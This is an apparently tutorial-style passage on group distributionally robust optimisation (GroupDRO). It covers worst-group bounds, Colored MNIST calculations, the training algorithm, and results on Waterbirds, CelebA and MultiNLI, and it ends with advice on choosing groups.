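A low training loss in the worst group does not guarantee a low loss on new data. Sagawa and colleagues define the worst-group generalisation gap as the worst group's true loss minus its training loss. One of their GroupDRO models classified nearly every CelebA training photograph correctly, but only 41.1% of the test photographs in its worst group.

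Held-out data give a fairer estimate, with a margin that depends on the size of the group. Suppose that there are $m$ groups, the losses lie between 0 and $B$, and nobody has used the held-out examples to train or choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group satisfies

$$L_g \;\le\; \hat{L}_g + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2 n_g}}$$

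where $\hat{L}_g$ is the average loss on $n_g$ held-out examples from the group. For error rates in four groups at 95% confidence, the margin is 20 percentage points with 56 examples and 2 points with 5,600.

### Outside the mixture set

If the test distribution lies outside the mixture set, the ceiling rises with its distance from the set. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

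$$\mathrm{TV}(Q, R) = \max_{A} |Q(A) - R(A)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. It is also the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, moving a share $t$ can raise the expected loss by at most $Bt$. Applying this to the mixture nearest to $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta) + B \min_{R \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{TV}(Q, R)$$

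Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove the middle step for fairness measures with a range of 1 and use it to handle unreliable group labels. Suppose 10% of a group's members carry another group's label, but the group's recorded share of the data is still correct. The distance between the true group and the recorded group is then at most 0.1, so the true group's error rate can exceed the recorded group's by at most 10 percentage points.

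The bound quickly stops being useful as the distance grows. If the worst training group has an error rate of 20%, the limit is 30% at a distance of 0.1 and 100% at a distance of 0.8, which rules nothing out. A new hospital can easily be that far away. Given equal numbers of examples from $Q$ and $R$, the best possible classifier identifies the source with accuracy $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. If a classifier can tell a new hospital's slides from a training mixture 90% of the time, the distance from that mixture is at least about 0.8. The model may still work well on the new slides, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

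Bounds designed for unseen domains use less demanding distances. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, count only the differences that a chosen family of classifiers could detect. They bound the error on a new domain by the sum of four terms:

- a weighted average of the errors on the training domains
- the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture
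- the largest distance between any two training domains
- the disagreement between the new domain and that mixture about the correct labels

Without data from the new domain, nobody can estimate how far it is from the training data or how much the labels disagree, so a team has to assume that both differences are small. Theorists are still refining such bounds. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) adds a term that depends on the curvature of the space of distributions.

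Some assumption limiting how domains may differ is unavoidable. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, describe minimising the worst loss over all possible domains as impossible without one.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a case in which the worst training loss is a poor guide. They compare the errors of three classifiers that predict the same yes-or-no outcome:

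| What the classifier uses | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses the unstable clue has the lowest worst-case error over the training domains, 4%, so minimising that error selects it. In those domains, the clue can almost always be used to tell when the outcome differs from what its causes would predict, but in the new domain it is no better than a coin toss. The classifier based on a stable effect had a worst training error only one percentage point higher and would have worked almost as well in the new domain as in the old ones.

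### Colored MNIST, grouped in two ways

Colored MNIST is simple enough to work out in full. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped each label with 25% probability. They coloured the images so that in training, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

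*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) simplifies each image to two bits, one for the shape (0–4 or 5–9) and one for the colour. With this simplification and equally common labels, two simple rules have the following accuracies:

| Rule | 90% training environment | 80% training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Predict from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

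If each training environment is a group, minimising the worst group's loss selects the colour rule, because its worst-group accuracy is 80% and the shape rule's is 75%. The colour rule then scores 10% at test. Combining shape and colour would not raise the 80%, since colour is more often right when the two disagree. Reweighting the environments doesn't help either, because the colour rule's accuracy on any mixture of them is between 80% and 90%, which is still above the shape rule's 75%.

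The bound from the previous subsection holds here but is a poor guide to choosing between the rules. The nearest mixture to the test environment is the 80% training environment, at a distance of 0.7. For the colour rule, the bound is 20% + 70% = 90%, which equals its test error. For the shape rule, the bound is 95%, although the actual error is 25%. A team that chose the rule with the lower bound would choose the colour rule, which has the higher test error.

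Suppose each combination of colour and label is a group. The table shows each group's share of the three environments and each rule's accuracy within the group.

| Group | Share, 90% environment | Share, 80% environment | Share, test | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, label 1 | 45% | 40% | 5% | 100% | 75% |
| Green, label 1 | 5% | 10% | 45% | 0% | 75% |
| Red, label 0 | 5% | 10% | 45% | 0% | 75% |
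| Green, label 0 | 45% | 40% | 5% | 100% | 75% |

The colour rule's worst-group accuracy is now 0%, so the shape rule does better, with a worst-group accuracy of 75% and the same accuracy at test. No combination of shape and colour has a higher worst-group accuracy. If red images with label 1 and red images with label 0 have equal weight, colour gives no information about the label, and only shape helps predict it.

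The two groupings give different results because only one of the mixture sets contains the test environment. To write the test environment as a combination of the two training environments, the weights have to sum to one and reproduce the colour rule's 10% accuracy:

$$w_{90} + w_{80} = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_{90} + 0.8\,w_{80} = 0.1$$

The only solution is $w_{90} = -7$ and $w_{80} = 8$. For green images with label 1, for instance, −7 × 5% + 8 × 10% gives the required 45%. A mixture can't have a negative weight, so the test environment lies outside the set. (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method that does allow some negative weights.)

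With the four colour-label groups, the weights are the shares in the test column: 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The test environment is a mixture of groups that all occur in training, and the images within each group have the same distribution in every environment because the colouring depends only on the label. The guarantee therefore applies, and the shape rule's error on any mixture of the four groups is at most 25%.

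Both calculations use the same images and the same objective, so the guarantee depends on the groups chosen as well as on the data. The colour-label groups work because they reflect a judgement that the relation between colour and label may change. Splitting groups further can only enlarge the mixture set, and it can go too far, so the team also has to decide which clues to trust. If it also split each group by shape, one of the new groups would contain red images of digits 0–4 with label 1, which the shape rule always gets wrong. No rule could then guarantee better than 50% accuracy in the worst group, the same as random guessing.

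### Divergence balls

An uncertainty set doesn't have to use groups. A common alternative contains every distribution within a fixed divergence of the training distribution $P$. Hu and colleagues analysed sets of this form, called $f$-divergence balls:

$$\Big\{ Q \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[ f\Big( \frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)} \Big) \Big] \le \rho \Big\}$$

The ratio is the factor by which $Q$ changes the weight of an example, and $Q$ must not give weight to examples impossible under $P$. The function $f$ is convex with $f(1) = 0$, and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. With $f(r) = r \log r$, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

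The adversary can now reweight every example separately, so the set covers changes in proportions that nobody listed as groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this breadth can make models overly pessimistic, because they are trained to handle implausible distributions. In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the two training environments are pooled equally and the set allows any distribution that gives no example more than six times its training weight. That limit is just high enough to include the test environment, where green images with label 1 make up 45% of all images, up from 7.5% in training.

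The colour rule misclassifies 15% of the pooled data, so an adversary who gives those images sixfold weight raises its error to 90%. The shape rule misclassifies 25%, so the adversary can raise its error to 100%. The colour rule still has the lower worst-case error, even though the set now includes the environment in which it fails.

| Uncertainty set | Contains the test environment | Worst-case error, colour rule | Worst-case error, shape rule | Rule chosen |
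|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the two training environments | No | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| Mixtures of the four colour-label groups | Yes | 100% | 25% | Shape |
| Any reweighting up to sixfold | Yes | 90% | 100% | Colour |

The adversary defeats the shape rule by picking only images whose labels Arjovsky and colleagues flipped, so every digit has the wrong label. Restricting the adversary to mixtures of colour-label groups rules this out, because it then can't separate flipped from unflipped labels within a group.

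The example fits what Hu and colleagues proved for the 0-1 loss. They also proved related results for smooth losses such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For binary classification with finite data and a restricted model, a solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. The results are less discouraging for regression, where training and testing can use the same loss.

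An $f$-divergence ball around the training sample doesn't help with a new hospital either. As Jo and colleagues point out, it can only reweight the examples already in the sample. Wasserstein distance measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball can include new examples. Its usefulness depends on the radius and on how we measure distance between examples. A slight change in staining might be a short move, but a radius large enough to reach a very different hospital could also include so many unrealistic images that no model would do well on all of them.

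## Training with GroupDRO when every test group is in the data

If every test group occurs in the training data and the distribution within each group stays the same, a model with a low loss on its worst group will have a low average loss however the group proportions change. Sagawa and colleagues developed an algorithm that lowers this worst-group loss on the training data. They found that keeping it low on new data is harder, at least for large neural networks.

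### How the algorithm works

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a few training examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters slightly the opposite way. GroupDRO also keeps a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups. The weights sum to one and typically start out equal. Each step has five parts:

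1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for every group.
2. Draw a training example $(x, y)$ from that group and compute the model's loss on it, $\ell(\theta; x, y)$.
3. Raise the group's weight exponentially with the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
5. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

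The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the parameters change.

Suppose a model is training on the four Waterbirds groups with $\eta_q = 0.5$. The algorithm first draws a waterbird on land. The model gives the correct label a probability of 13.5%, so the cross-entropy loss is 2.0. The group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × $e^{1.0}$ = 0.680, which brings the total of the four weights to 1.430. Dividing each weight by this total gives 0.475 for this group and 0.175 for each of the others.

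The next example is a landbird on land. The model gives the correct label a probability of 90.5%, so the loss is 0.1. This group's weight rises from 0.175 to 0.175 × $e^{0.05}$ = 0.184, or 0.182 after renormalising.

| Group | Starting weight | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
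| Landbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.182 |

The algorithm multiplies the waterbird's gradient by 0.475 and the landbird's by 0.182, so the waterbird has 2.6 times the influence before counting its larger loss. Real training runs change the weights more slowly. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, set $\eta_q$ to 0.01, which would have raised the waterbird group's weight only from 0.250 to 0.254.

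The landbirds' weight rose although the model had classified the bird correctly. Losses are never negative, so a group's weight can fall only when the weights of other groups rise. Over a long run, the weights depend on accumulated losses. If groups $a$ and $b$ start with equal weights and their losses so far add up to $S_a$ and $S_b$, then

$$\frac{q_a}{q_b} = \exp\big(\eta_q (S_a - S_b)\big)$$

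A group therefore gains weight relative to the others while its loss is higher than theirs, and loses weight once its loss is lower.

GroupDRO processes examples in batches, and about 22% of ordinary random batches of 128 Waterbirds photographs would contain no waterbirds on land. Drawing the groups equally often makes rare groups appear in batches more regularly.

An earlier algorithm for the same objective picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and replaced this choice with gradual changes to the group weights. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

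### What the convergence proof covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex in the parameters. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one.

Suppose also that the loss is at most $B$, the length of its gradient at most $G$ and the length of the parameter vector at most $R$. Average the parameters over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the worst-group loss of this averaged model and the lowest possible one. Then

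$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{40\,\big(G^2 R^2 + B^2 \ln m\big)}$$

The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound guarantees an expected difference below 0.1 after about 153,000 steps.

Better algorithms exist for problems with many groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* that the number of examples needed under this bound grows as $m^2 \log m$, whereas $m \log m$ is enough. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) draw each group with a probability equal to its weight instead of drawing all groups equally often. They also prove that the number of examples must grow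 at least in proportion to $m$ for any algorithm.

None of these proofs covers ordinary neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Practitioners also rarely average the parameters over the whole run. When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the proof covers only the training loss.

### Three datasets with a very small group

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on three datasets, each with a spurious attribute and at least one very small group.

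| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

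The Waterbirds backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each type are on water and half on land, which leaves enough examples of the rare groups to measure accuracy. Because these proportions differ from those in training, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their training proportions when they calculated average test accuracy.

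In CelebA, blond hair predicts gender much better than dark hair does. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men in the training set. The dark-haired group is nearly balanced, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men.

In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task mentioned earlier, a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". According to the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions.

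### Why the method can fail in large networks

For the two image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on other photographs. For MultiNLI, they used BERT, a language model pretrained on other text. They first trained both networks with standard settings until each fitted nearly all its training data.

With ERM, accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On test data, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds, 94.8% for CelebA and 82.5% for MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. According to the conference slides by Sagawa and colleagues, the Waterbirds model misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land, 5% of waterbirds on water, 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land.

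GroupDRO and ERM had almost the same worst-group test accuracy on two of the datasets. GroupDRO reached 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM, and 66.4% on MultiNLI. It did better than ERM on Waterbirds, with 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly on all three datasets.

The average training loss is $\bar{L} = \sum_g (n_g/N) L_g$. No term in this sum is negative, so each group's loss satisfies

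$$L_g \le \frac{N}{n_g}\,\bar{L}$$

For waterbirds on land, $N/n_g$ is 4,795/56, or about 86. If the average training loss is 0.0001, this group's training loss is at most 0.0086. A network that fits every example therefore nearly minimises both objectives, leaving GroupDRO almost nothing to improve. The network may have memorised the 56 exceptions while relying on the background for every other bird.

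Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some models the weights on training examples have no effect on the final result. One such model is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so training can only add linear combinations of the training inputs to the starting parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the reachable models fits every label. ERM, fixed weights and GroupDRO all end at that model if they bring the training error to zero. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one.

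They also extended the result to extremely wide networks with squared loss and proved that linear classifiers with the usual classification loss end up with the same decision boundary. These proofs assume that training continues until the model fits all the data and that every example keeps a positive weight. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds suggests that the theory doesn't exactly describe ordinary networks.

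### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms, a stronger L2 penalty and early stopping. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted all the training data. They cut the number of passes through the data from 300 to one for Waterbirds, from 50 to one for CelebA, and from 20 to three for MultiNLI.

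The table shows worst-group accuracy on the training and test data.

| Dataset | Setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | GroupDRO, training | GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
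| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone did not improve accuracy on the worst group, and with ERM it lowered that accuracy on both image datasets. This happens because a regularised network can't fit every training example, and ERM keeps the average loss lowest by concentrating the errors in a small group. GroupDRO gives up accuracy in the larger groups instead. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of the worst group's improvement carries over to new data.

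The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties had no effect or made performance slightly worse, but early stopping helped. In Zhai and colleagues' theory, a wide network stays close to the ERM solution if the penalty is too weak to reduce its fit to the training data.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, tested another form of regularisation, adding random noise to each gradient. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 78.0% with noise, compared with 75.9% for GroupDRO with an L2 penalty. On a dataset of animal and plant photographs, noise did worse, with 56.4% compared with 67.3%. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* instead changes the loss function so that the weights still matter when a network fits all its training data.

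GroupDRO can help even when the groups are not chosen perfectly. In another CelebA experiment with a strong L2 penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, which together with hair colour gave 64 groups. GroupDRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it was trained on those four groups and 37.8% for ERM.

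### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong regularisation, small groups do worse on new data than their training results suggest. In the Waterbirds model with a strong L2 penalty, the difference between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for this difference to each group's training loss $\hat{L}_g$:

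$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, like the margin in Hoeffding's inequality. The team chooses the constant $C$ using validation data. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, the allowance for the 56 waterbirds on land is 2/√56 = 0.27. For landbirds on land, which number 3,498 according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), it is only 0.03. The two groups therefore count as equally bad in the objective when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

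The allowance does not depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. It affects training by changing which group counts as the worst, and therefore how much weight each group receives. It would have no effect in ERM, because it would add the same constant to every model's loss.

The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C = 4$ favoured the small groups too much, at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The groups there are much larger, so a $C$ of 2 would give blond men an advantage of only about 0.05 over the largest group.

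### Why not use fixed weights?

A simpler method is to upweight small groups by a fixed amount, for example by sampling every group equally often and weighting the sampled examples equally. This is a form of importance weighting, which weights examples to imitate a chosen test distribution. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and GroupDRO, tuning each method's regularisation and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. GroupDRO could also use the size adjustment.

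| Dataset | Measure on test data | ERM | Fixed upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

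On the image datasets, fixed upweighting achieved most of the improvement. Its 5.6-point difference from GroupDRO on CelebA is uncertain, because the standard deviations of the two results are 2.8 and 2.3 points. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO was clearly better. Equal sampling gives the smallest of the six groups about 23 times its natural share of the training, even after the model has learned that group well. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this gave the rare group too much emphasis and the others too little. GroupDRO instead shifts weight away from a group once its loss falls below the others'.

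GroupDRO does not always beat fixed weights. When Kulynych and colleagues repeated the comparison, GroupDRO scored 75.9% on MultiNLI against 68.1% for fixed weights, but 84.5% against 89.0% on CelebA. Later evidence also favours simple balancing in many cases.

The 91.4% for Waterbirds and 88.9% for CelebA are still common reference values, but they apply to training the whole network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports 65.4% and 75.7% for a version of GroupDRO that retrains only the last layer. The paper also uses simpler training for the other layers and a different evaluation set, so the results are not directly comparable.

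Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some set of fixed weights makes the GroupDRO solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss, provided the set of possible models is convex and some technical conditions hold. This can fail for non-convex losses, as they showed with a counterexample that uses two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The table shows a simplified version of the counterexample with the same worst-case losses.

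| Parameter setting | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

$\theta^*$ minimises GroupDRO's objective. If $z_1$ has a fixed weight $w$ and $z_2$ has a weight of $1-w$, the weighted loss is $1-w$ at $\theta_1$, $w$ at $\theta_2$ and 0.6 at $\theta^*$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$. This could not happen if the losses were convex, because the setting halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points and would be better than $\theta^*$.

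The counterexample proves that good fixed weights don't always exist, but they may still exist for a particular network. On MultiNLI, equal sampling may have been the wrong choice of weights. Even where good weights exist, finding them requires solving the worst-case problem, so fixed weights would save no work.

### Faults to watch for

A wide gap between training and validation accuracy in the smallest group means that the network is memorising that group. A team can check for this by plotting both accuracies for every group during training. The team can respond to a wide gap by strengthening the regularisation, stopping earlier or raising $C$.

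These choices need a validation set with enough examples from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier without their balanced Waterbirds validation set. The validation set in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* keeps the skewed proportions and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so each photograph accounts for almost 8 percentage points of that group's accuracy.

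Researchers also usually select models by worst-group validation accuracy, as Jo and colleagues did. Roder and Schweighofer instead used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and their GroupDRO model reached 82.2% in the worst Waterbirds group. That stopping rule may explain part of the shortfall from 91.4%. When they removed both minority groups from the training data, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%.

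Group weights can also become unstable. If one group's loss is on average 0.5 higher than another's and the algorithm draws each group 100 times, then with $\eta_q = 0.01$ the group with the higher loss ends up with 1.6 times the other's weight. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, it ends up with 148 times the weight, so the model trains on almost nothing else. The weights reflect accumulated losses, so they may be slow to recover even after the other groups' losses have risen.

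Johnny and colleagues describe such a collapse onto one hard group as a known problem with large step sizes on small datasets. In one of their tasks, a group had only five training scans. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) analyses a version of GroupDRO in which changing one training example shifts the weights by at most an amount inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

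A smaller $\eta_q$ slows these swings, but it doesn't help if a group's loss stays high because its labels are unreliable. Soma and colleagues describe a variant that caps each group's weight. With four groups and a cap of 0.5, the objective becomes the average loss of the two worst groups. This stops any single group from dominating the objective, but the guarantee then covers only mixtures in which no group makes up more than half of the data. *STaR-DRO* (2026) keeps the range of possible weights but limits how much they can multiply the training loss.

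GroupDRO can also reduce average accuracy, as it did in all three tuned comparisons with ERM. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that gains in minority groups came with lower confidence, and sometimes lower accuracy, in majority groups. In a set of 1,000 Waterbirds photographs with the same group proportions as the training set, about 12 would show waterbirds on land. GroupDRO would misclassify about three fewer of these than ERM, but 35 more photographs overall.

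This trade makes more sense if rare groups could become common. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies GroupDRO to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, because doctors may order different combinations of tests as clinical practice changes.

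## Choosing the groups, and what to do without group labels

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, so a team has to choose the groups and then pay people to label the examples. If the groups are badly chosen, GroupDRO can do worse than ERM. Because annotation is expensive, researchers have developed methods that need fewer group labels, and some of these match GroupDRO on the usual datasets.

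### What each grouping protects against

A team can group its data by an attribute, the label, both together, or the source. GroupDRO then prepares the model only for changes in the proportions of those groups. In training set 1 from the scanner example, 3,600 of the 4,000 images pair pneumonia with a portable scanner or a healthy patient with a fixed one. Suppose two hospitals each supplied half of every group, and a model ignores the lungs and diagnoses pneumonia whenever the scanner is portable.

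| Groups | Change that the groups cover | Worst-group accuracy of this model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner type | One scanner type becomes more common | 90% |
| Diagnosis | Pneumonia becomes more or less common | 90% |
| Hospital | One hospital sends more of the images | 90% |
| Diagnosis and scanner type | The link between scanner and diagnosis changes | 0% |

Grouping by scanner, diagnosis or hospital alone is too coarse here. Each group contains nine images that fit the shortcut for every one that doesn't, so the model's errors have little effect on the group's average. Grouping by diagnosis and scanner together separates out the 400 images that the model gets wrong.

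The coarser groupings still have uses. Grouping by diagnosis is useful when a disease may become more common. Grouping by an attribute such as sex is useful when the goal is fairness, and Yang and colleagues point out that GroupDRO's objective is then identical to minimax fairness, which aims for the best possible result in the worst-off group. Grouping by source can help when hospitals differ in ways that nobody can list, but it covers only new mixtures of the same hospitals, which is why grouping by environment led to the colour rule in Colored MNIST. If the link between hospital and diagnosis may change, as in CXRMultisite, the groups should combine hospital and diagnosis.

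Groups can also be too fine. If the team split each diagnosis-scanner group into ten equal age bands, the bands in the two small groups would have 20 images each. Even if the model's true accuracy were 80% in every band, the worst of the 20 small bands would typically score about 65% by chance on a held-out set with these counts, and the team could mistake that for a real weakness. Small groups also hurt training, because GroupDRO can overfit to them, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

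Dividing groups a little more finely seems to do no harm. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, randomly divided four label-attribute groups into eight and found no significant difference in performance, though they did not try dozens of groups.

GroupDRO also assumes that each example belongs to only one group, which is awkward for online comments that mention several identities. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups of comments but had to train GroupDRO on four coarser ones, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity.

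### When the groups miss the cause

A gap in accuracy between two groups doesn't mean those groups are the right ones for training. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and electrocardiogram wires appeared in different shares of men's and women's images, and that the model used them as signs of disease. Once researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

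Alloula and colleagues recreated this pattern in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and the visible gap is between the sexes. The attribute matches the label in 95% of the training examples for one sex and 80% for the other, but in only 50% of the test examples. They then trained models with 15 groupings. The table averages the results of GroupDRO and balanced resampling, and "subgroup" means sex or its equivalent in the other datasets.

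| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse subgroup | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Subgroup | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and subgroup | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Label and spurious attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label, spurious attribute and subgroup | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex therefore did less to equalise performance between the sexes than grouping by label and pacemaker did. The one-point losses relative to ERM are within the variation between runs. But on a broader measure of test performance, subgroup-based training did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments, which included two other training methods.

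The pattern arises because each grouping allows a different set of mixtures. Any mixture of the two sexes keeps the agreement between pacemaker and label at 80% to 95%, so it can't match the 50% in the test data. Grouping by pacemaker alone or by label alone keeps the agreement at 87.5%, whatever the weights. Grouping by both label and pacemaker lets the weights produce any level of agreement.

Errors in the group labels reduced performance less than choosing the wrong attribute did. Performance fell once more than 10% of the label-attribute annotations were wrong, but it remained above ERM's. With half of them wrong, accuracy in the worse subgroup was still 74.1%. This fits the earlier CelebA experiment, in which GroupDRO still helped when lipstick was used in place of gender.

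These experiments cover only spurious correlations, and Alloula and colleagues knew the cause because they had built it in. A team with a real dataset has to look for the cause by examining the model's errors. If the team has no idea whether its annotated attributes are related to the problem, Alloula and colleagues advise against using them for training.

### Simpler methods when the groups are known

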